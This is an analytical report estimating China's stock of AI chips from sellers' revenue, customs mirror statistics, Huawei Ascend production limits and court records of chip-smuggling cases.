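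Coverage of identified chips was much worse. The dataset contained only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for China, 8,000 of the roughly 310,000 Hopper chips that press reports attributed to ByteDance, and none of Tencent's reported 230,000. This is partly because many Chinese entries give a system's performance but not its chips. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to which companies hold China's compute. Its estimate that China has 15% of the performance in the worldwide sample also depends on the researchers having found about the same share of Chinese systems as of American ones.

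These comparisons also rule out press claims that China has thousands of times more compute than other lists show. The dataset held 146 exaFLOP/s of Chinese capacity for 2024, one-fifth of IDC's total for that year and one-eleventh of the official total a year later. Misreading petaFLOP/s as exaFLOP/s inflates a figure a thousandfold. Comparing the official total with the Top500 can also produce an enormous ratio, because the Top500 ranks machines by their speed on 64-bit numbers and has had no new Chinese entries since 2022.

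## Sellers' accounts and customs records

China's official totals combine chips from every source, so analysts use sellers' accounts to estimate how many China imported. Nvidia and AMD report revenue every quarter, and analysts can convert it into numbers of chips fairly reliably. Customs records sometimes show goods that no seller reported selling to China, but they give values for broad product categories rather than chip counts.

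### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports how much it earns from AI hardware but rarely how many chips of each type it sells. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI makes the conversion:

Number of chips = compute revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ average price

Compute revenue covers chips and servers but leaves out most networking equipment. The researchers subtract 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. They divide the rest among the chips on sale, mostly using executives' comments about which products were growing or ending. They take prices from press reports and analysts.

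The H20 calculation starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. About 13% of that, or $13.3 billion, came from the H20. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, bringing the total to about $17.9 billion. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data to count 1.5 million H20s, which implies an average price of about $12,000. If the real price was $10,000, the same revenue would mean about 1.8 million chips, adding 44,000 H100 equivalents.

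Uncertainty about prices is a weakness of the method. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's allocation of revenue put those sales at $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. Huang's numbers look rounded, and the average price may have been nearer $30,000, which would reduce the count to 4.2 million.

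Nvidia also reports revenue by region, but those figures don't reliably show where chips end up. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) notes that Nvidia assigns sales to the customer's billing location rather than the place it ships to. A Chinese company's purchases through a subsidiary in Singapore could appear under Singapore. Chips designed for China, such as the H20, largely avoid this problem. Few buyers elsewhere had reason to want them, so Epoch AI assigns the vast majority to Chinese companies.

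AMD is harder to analyze because it reports its Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors in one revenue figure. It disclosed that Instinct sales were more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate sales by quarter and by chip model.

### Legal sales before the H200

The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates of what Chinese buyers bought legally, based on Epoch AI's data.

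| Chip | Seller | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 197,789 | 62,363 | 13% |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,077 | 38,175 | 8% |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,423 | 116,423 | 25% |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,352 | 223,658 | 48% |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 582 | 0.1% |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 21,523 | 5% |
| Total | | 1,966,141 | 462,724 | |

The 90% interval for the total runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, about 15% below the estimate to 23% above it. This is the narrowest range for any part of China's compute. By comparison, the top of ChinaTalk's interval for smuggled chips is nearly seven times the bottom.

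Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, so analysts must guess what fraction went to China. Epoch AI's Nvidia data also begin in 2022, although the A100 went on sale in 2020. At Epoch AI's price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, the A100s in ChinaTalk's estimate would have cost $2 billion to $3 billion. China usually accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center sales, and a fifth of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2023 alone was about $2.3 billion, so the estimate may leave out chips from earlier years, such as the 10,000 that High-Flyer bought in 2021. Another 100,000 A100s would add about 32,000 H100e, but the total would still be inside the interval.

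The entry for AMD's MI308X looks too high. ChinaTalk describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 but counts each one as 0.66 H100e, more than four times as much as an H20. A chip that fast would have a total processing performance of about 10,500, and the October 2023 rules barred chips rated at 4,800 or more. If the MI308X matched the H20, AMD's entry would fall from about 21,500 H100e to 4,900. The number sold is also doubtful, because You and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether AMD had ever shipped the chip in large quantities. But removing AMD's entry entirely would lower the total by only 5%.

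Sales figures also include chips that are not yet installed. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. The chips may then take weeks or months to enter service.

### The H200 in 2026

ChinaTalk left out the H200 because the regulatory status of Chinese orders for it was unresolved. By May 2026 Washington had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Counting those licences as imports would have added as many as 750,000 H100e to an estimate, more than all of China's earlier legal purchases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’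 despite approvals*.

By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would amount to 80,000 to 110,000 H200s, enough for eight to eleven such deliveries, so the two figures are consistent if most of the licensed companies received a batch. However, Nvidia didn't disclose how much of the revenue came from the H200, according to Financial Express.

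The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are probably unsold stock. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If these are mostly the same chips and Nvidia still owns them, they wouldn't appear in its revenue. They also couldn't all be running in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 would need about 625 megawatts of IT power, while the city's data centers have about 581 megawatts in total.

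A reasonable working estimate is therefore that about 100,000 H200s are on the mainland, which would raise China's legal imports to around 560,000 H100e. Releasing the chips in Hong Kong would roughly double that.

### What customs records measure

Sellers' accounts usually can't show what happens to a chip after the first sale. Customs records can help, because an importing country records what arrives regardless of who sold it. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, compiled monthly figures for AI-related imports worldwide alongside counts of AI clusters. They considered the cluster counts only a lower bound for China.

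Countries classify traded goods with a shared system of numeric codes, none of which is specific to AI. AI servers usually fall under 8471.50 and accelerator boards under 8473.30. The broader heading 8471 also includes laptops. Processors that aren't mounted on a board fall under 8542.31, as do the processors and controllers in many other products. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under that code at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's total compute revenue for roughly the same year was $38.9 billion.

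Even if a category contained only AI chips, outsiders would need to know which chips they were to convert its dollar value into compute. Each H20 cost Chinese buyers about $12,000 and counts as 0.15 H100e, so they paid about $80,000 per H100e. In the largest American smuggling case, which involves servers from the US company Supermicro, the price was about $17,700 per H100e. The same import value could therefore represent more than four times as much compute in one shipment as in another.

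Routes through third countries also make trade data harder to interpret, because the data record goods at each border and chips cross several borders between manufacture, testing and installation. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) gives the example of South Korea, which imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there, despite being one of the world's most important chipmakers. James reported that an H200 bound for China has to pass through the United States for inspection. A chip made in Taiwan might therefore enter the import statistics of the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China in turn, and adding up those imports would count it three times.

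C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched for records that named the chip instead of relying on the broad codes. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips, including A100s and H100s, routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some high-value shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round. At H100 prices, $13.4 million would buy about 500 chips, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Searching for named chips can reveal a route, but it misses any shipment whose paperwork describes the goods vaguely or falsely.

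### Where the world's AI chips end up

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI concludes that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

The Chinese share of "about 10%" is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China, which is 9% of the 20 million it used as a world total. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. They may also cover different periods, and the world total grew quickly in 2026. With a world total of 20 million, each percentage point is 200,000 H100e, so "about 10%" is too rough to settle arguments over a few hundred thousand chips.

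In these shares, a data center in Malaysia that serves ByteDance counts toward Malaysia. Smuggling is another problem for any estimate based on customs records. If a server enters Malaysia openly and leaves secretly, the records will still show it in Malaysia unless Chinese customs recorded its arrival.

### The Malaysian gap

Sometimes Chinese customs does record the arrival. Each international shipment should appear twice, as one country's export and another's import, and analysts call comparisons of the two records "mirror statistics". Epoch AI compared the records for servers and found that China reported $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

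Smuggling could produce this pattern because the incentives differ at the two borders. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin, so a smuggler there has a reason to hide them. The importer in China has less to fear because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal there, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

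The Supermicro case can be used to convert the $3.2 billion gap into computing power. It involves about $2.5 billion of servers containing some 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which together equal about 141,000 H100e. At that price, about $17,700 per H100e, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e.

This figure assumes that all the missing exports were AI servers, that they held the same mix of chips as Supermicro's servers, and that Chinese customs recorded prices close to Supermicro's. The table shows how the result changes with other chips and prices.

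| Assumption | Price per H100e | H100e for $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's prices and mix | $17,700 | 180,000 |
| Same mix at 1.5 to 2 times the price | $26,600 to $35,500 | 90,000 to 120,000 |
| H100 servers at $34,000 per chip | $34,000 | 94,000 |
| Servers at $407,000, with eight B200s each | $20,300 | 157,000 |
| H20s at $12,000 each | $80,000 | 40,000 |

The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The fourth uses the value of 30 AI servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026, with an assumed number and type of chip. The 180,000 figure is probably too high, because smugglers mostly moved Hopper chips in 2024 and a Chinese importer would normally declare the price it paid, including the markup. An importer that understated the price to save tax would lower the estimate.

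Mirror statistics rarely match exactly, even when trade is reported honestly. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values don't, but those costs would have to be more than five times the value of the servers to explain this gap. Shipping delays can't explain much of it either, unless shipments were heavily bunched around the start of 2024. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month's delay between departure and arrival would account for about 5% of the gap.

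Misclassification is more plausible. Malaysian exporters might file servers under the code for parts, and comparing neighboring codes in both countries' data would show whether the missing value turns up there. But finding it there would not rule out smuggling, because smugglers also use false codes. The servers seized in October were passing through the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

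Of the innocent explanations, re-exports could most easily account for a gap of billions of dollars. Import statistics usually list the country where goods were made, even if they arrived from somewhere else. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong would count as Malaysian in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Analysts could test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are large enough to explain the gap. They would also need the number or weight of the servers to distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, which are legal to sell to China and cost far less.

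Other evidence shows that Malaysia had enough hardware and that at least some of it reached China. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan shipped $6.45 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025 alone, twice the two-year gap. Many buyers may have had lawful reasons, since Malaysia was building data centers and a US rule due in May threatened to restrict sales. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the required export permits for the sale.

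Epoch AI calls the trade data "consistent with" smuggling, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Some of the $3.2 billion gap may be lawful trade, but the figure also excludes servers that smugglers hid from customs in both countries and anything that reached China by another route.

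## Estimating how many AI chips China makes

Chips made in China for Chinese buyers don't cross a border, so they don't appear in customs records. Analysts instead estimate how many are made from what the factories can produce, then compare the result with reported sales. The two figures often differ, mainly because Huawei built many of its chips from stockpiled foreign parts.

### From wafers to finished chips

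An AI chip such as Huawei's Ascend 910C is a package of several parts. The processors are dies, rectangles of silicon cut from a round wafer. Beside them sit stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed the processors with data. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, can make the dies, but the memory comes from other companies. The scarcer part limits the number of finished chips:

Logic limit = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

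Memory limit = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

Finished chips = the lower of the two limits × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of chips that survive assembly.

SemiAnalysis published the best-known figures for this calculation. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC would be able to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 a month in 2026, and assumed that Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 of them. The table uses these figures to calculate production for 2026. Epoch AI gives the area of a 910C die as about 665 square millimeters, so roughly 80 fit on a standard 300-millimeter wafer. The 40% yield is an assumption based on reports that SMIC's yields were below 50%.

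| Step | Input | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for Ascend dies | 20,000 a month | 240,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 80 per wafer | 19.2 million |
| Working dies | 40% yield | 7.7 million |
| Logic limit | 2 dies per 910C | 3.8 million chips |
| Memory limit | 2 million stacks, 8 per 910C | 250,000 chips |
| Finished chips | 80% packaging yield | 200,000 chips |

Accounting for the limited memory supply lowers the estimate of chip production by more than 90%. Patel and colleagues reached a similar result. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

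While memory is this scarce, errors in the other inputs hardly change the estimate. About 1,300 wafers a month would supply the dies for 250,000 chips. SMIC's capacity is disputed. 世界新聞網's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* ("Huawei fights back: AI chip shipments to double this year"), relaying the Wall Street Journal, gives only about 30,000 advanced wafers a month for 2025, but even that is far more than Huawei could use. Yield could also be much lower than 40%, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on a small smartphone chip would manage only 12% on an 800-square-millimeter die. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, which would still be enough for 1.7 million chips.

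Small differences in how analysts read the memory figures have a much larger effect. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches in December rather than its average for the year, and assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

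Packaging capacity could also limit chip production. Epoch AI assumes that it doesn't, and notes that if it does, its estimates of how many chips can be made with Chinese HBM are upper bounds.

### Stockpiles of foreign parts

Huawei has shipped far more AI chips than it could have made with Chinese memory alone. It obtained both dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad, some of them in violation of US export controls.

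The dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, through intermediaries who didn't reveal that they were ordering for Huawei. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials who put the number at more than 2 million (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Patel and colleagues later estimated more than 2.9 million. At a House hearing in July 2026, a congresswoman cited a figure of about 3 million from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to identify their makers (聯合新聞網, *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, 2026, "US commerce official: making chips for Chinese shell companies breaks the rules"). The best current estimate is about 2.9 million, though the two higher figures may share sources.

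That would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that only about 75% get through packaging, which would leave 1.1 million.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. TSMC's dies could therefore account for all of these chips. SemiAnalysis believes SMIC made some of the dies, but Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the 910C. So it is hard to infer how many AI dies SMIC can make from Huawei's shipments up to the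 end of 2025.

Most of the imported HBM came from Samsung. Washington announced controls on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in the interim. SemiAnalysis puts the whole stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

To estimate how much HBM Huawei had left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI assumes that the company received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including packaging losses, leaving 2.8 million, enough for about 280,000 finished 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 for HBM smuggled in 2025, which it infers from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls "highly speculative". The stockpiles of TSMC dies and HBM were probably both nearly gone by late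 2026. SemiAnalysis expected the dies to run out by about June, and in Epoch AI's model the HBM runs out by the end of the year.

### Rival estimates of Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 as its central case and 800,000 as a deliberately high one. IDC has since reported about 812,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

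| Estimate | Date | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Up to 200,000 | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| McGuire, central case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| IDC | 2026 | 812,000 | None given |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

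SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 was within 1% of IDC's figure, although SemiAnalysis published it two-thirds of the way through the year. The Commerce Department's figure was about four times too low as a forecast of supply. Kessler, quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, referred to "production capacity", so he may have left out the stockpiled dies. If so, the figure could be right, since nobody has shown how many dies SMIC contributed. But he also projected that most or all of the 200,000 would go to companies in China, which sounds like a forecast of finished chips.

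McGuire's central estimate was about half the reported number, partly because he appears to have misread a SemiAnalysis forecast. He says the firm forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but its own text gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. The figure he presented as double the highest public estimate was close to what Huawei shipped.

Huawei's reported revenue seems low for these shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives $7.5 billion for 2025, or about $9,200 per chip if Huawei shipped 812,000. Epoch AI had put the price of the older 910B at around $16,000, and at that price the revenue would cover only about 470,000 chips. Huawei may have given large discounts. It also installs chips in its own data centers, such as Horinger, and those chips may not count as sales.

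For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate is at least five times SemiAnalysis's, but the two firms barely disagree about Chinese HBM. Epoch AI divides Huawei's output by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

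Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT, so its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is unsurprisingly close to SemiAnalysis's forecast. SemiAnalysis had assumed that foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025. It had also considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei's 950PR can use slower memory because it is designed for the stage in which a model reads a user's request, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

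The 1.5 million figure is still a forecast. It matches the total that the Wall Street Journal reported from people familiar with the matter, but half of it is Huawei's production target for the 950PR, and Tom's Hardware reported that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* ("Huawei's Ascend AI chip overtakes Nvidia in China") points out that he gave no sales figures. Nvidia was delivering so few chips to China in 2026 that his claim would be true even if Huawei fell far short of its target.

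Some reports count dies instead of chips, which can double the apparent output because a chip such as Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*. That total includes dies already in stock and is enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

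These disagreements have less effect on estimates of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. Its intervals allow at most 6%. McGuire's high case also gives about 4% for 2026, because he assumed more chips from both companies. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects its output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

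### The count by maker

ChinaTalk estimated the stock of Chinese-made chips by adding up each designer's cumulative sales. The last column of the table gives IDC's figures for shipments in 2025 alone. The figures for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar are calculated from the percentages in *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes*.

| Maker | Chips sold to date | H100e | IDC's 2025 shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
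| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 201,798 | 812,000 for all Ascends |
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 498,971 | Included above |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | about 83,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | Not given |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | about 50,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | Not given |
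| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,075 | about 66,000 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,304 | Not given |
| Total | 2,445,000 | about 904,000 | 1.65 million |

The 90% interval for the total is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e. Huawei accounts for about half the chips but 77% of the computing power, so the total depends mostly on the two Huawei rows. Those rows add up to 1.25 million chips, close to the 1.31 million that SemiAnalysis gives for 2024 and 2025 together. Both counts rest on outside analysts' work, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

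Prospectuses help with the smaller companies, because they often give the number of products sold as well as revenue, and analysts can check one against the other. But a prospectus covers sales only up to a cutoff date. ChinaTalk's numbers for several small makers run only to about mid-2025, and its figure of 25,000 chips for MetaX is well below what IDC's data imply for 2025 alone. Correcting the MetaX figure would add only about 10,000 H100 equivalents, and the five smallest makers by computing power together account for 4% of the total. Huawei isn't listed and publishes no prospectus.

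IDC's category of "accelerator cards" also appears to be broad, so its figures should be read with caution. It counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, but the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold that spring was only about 380,000 chips. Most of the rest were presumably weaker products. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecasts 2.123 million "high-end" Chinese accelerators for 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's 1.65 million.

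The figure of 904,000 H100e mostly reflects sales through the end of 2025. If Huawei reaches Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, that year's chips alone will almost double the total.

### Paper speed and useful output

All these conversions use the makers' specifications. According to Epoch AI, the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests, while its specifications imply 76% or more. Counting each 910C as 0.6 H100e would lower China's total to about 795,000 H100e.

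The number format makes a larger difference. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR as the only Chinese AI processor that supports FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format used to train models such as DeepSeek-V3. The 910B and 910C must do this work in 16-bit format, at about half the speed that their H100e figures assume. Halving the figures in both Huawei rows gives a total of about 554,000, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval. This total is a better estimate for FP8 training, but it understates capacity for serving users, because developers can often use 8-bit whole numbers for that instead.

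Immature software further reduces the useful output of Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a run to finish. Judging by Meituan's LongCat-2.0, large runs on Chinese chips have since become possible, but Nvidia's software is still far more mature.

The 950PR will make on-paper performance figures harder to interpret because it has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. A data center full of 950PRs could process long prompts quickly but generate the answers slowly.

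## Smuggling cases in court and in the press

Nvidia's accounts record smuggled chips as sales to customers outside China. Evidence that particular chips then went to China comes mainly from prosecutions and press investigations. Epoch AI counted about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, in these cases up to the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power, and nobody has publicly traced most of the chips in either case to China.

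### What a case can establish

An American indictment sets out what prosecutors say they can prove. A grand jury has to approve it, but usually hears only the prosecution's side and applies a much lower standard of proof than a trial jury. A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the offence and faces punishment for it. However, the plea covers only that person's conduct and may not establish how many chips were smuggled. A guilty verdict means a jury found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt, but it may not establish the number either, since a single illegal shipment can be enough to convict.

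Reporters can interview sellers in China whom American prosecutors can't reach. Those sellers aren't breaking Chinese law, but they have a commercial reason to exaggerate their stock. Reporters can't compel anyone to hand over records, and nobody cross-examines their sources.

### The records a shipment leaves

Smuggling usually starts with a company, often in Southeast Asia, that can buy the chips legally. It may be a shell company or a real business that never uses the hardware. Brokers arrange the sale to a Chinese customer, a carrier moves the goods, and a reseller may find the final buyer.

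A case from October 2026 shows what evidence these steps produce. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reported that the indictment cites a purchase order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. A packing list shows the servers going to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged conspirator then told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

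Without the email, the purchase order and packing list would look like a lawful sale, because servers of this kind needed no US licence for Malaysia. Prosecutors also have bank records. According to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Payments on that scale from shipping companies, which have no obvious use for AI servers, are suspicious but don't show where the servers ended up.

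EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported on 1 December 2026 that the Commerce Department would require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for some US-headquartered firms. The licensing requirement may mean there is more paperwork to draw on in future cases.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro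 often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment explicitly traces only some of them to China, at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. If Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and chips for the whole case also apply to those servers, they contained about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e.

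Prosecutors are less specific about the rest. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, they say Company-1 couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers were diverted. Its count of 141,000 H100e for the case corresponds to the top of that range.

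The defendants allegedly hid the missing hardware by setting up thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses. Supermicro's auditors inspected some of these in August 2025. The Commerce Department carried out a later inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to loosen and move labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who counts boxes or reads serial numbers could therefore report that every server is present when none of them works.

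Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and one of obstructing justice, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. His plea makes it hard to argue that the scheme was invented. But a conspiracy conviction doesn't depend on the number of servers, so it doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

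Liaw's trial could produce firmer figures, but it has probably been delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave the trial date as 2 November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), a less established source, later reported a delay to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro.

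Tom's Hardware also reports that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Supermicro is not a defendant. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls the alleged conduct a violation of company policies, and in August the company said that its current senior leaders hadn't known about the scheme.

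### Smaller prosecutions

The Hao Global case shows that the dollar value in a press release can be a poor guide to the number of chips. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that, according to the plea agreement, are believed to have reached China.

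Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors have charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called Sandkyan, and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. This would have hidden the chips from a search like C4ADS's.

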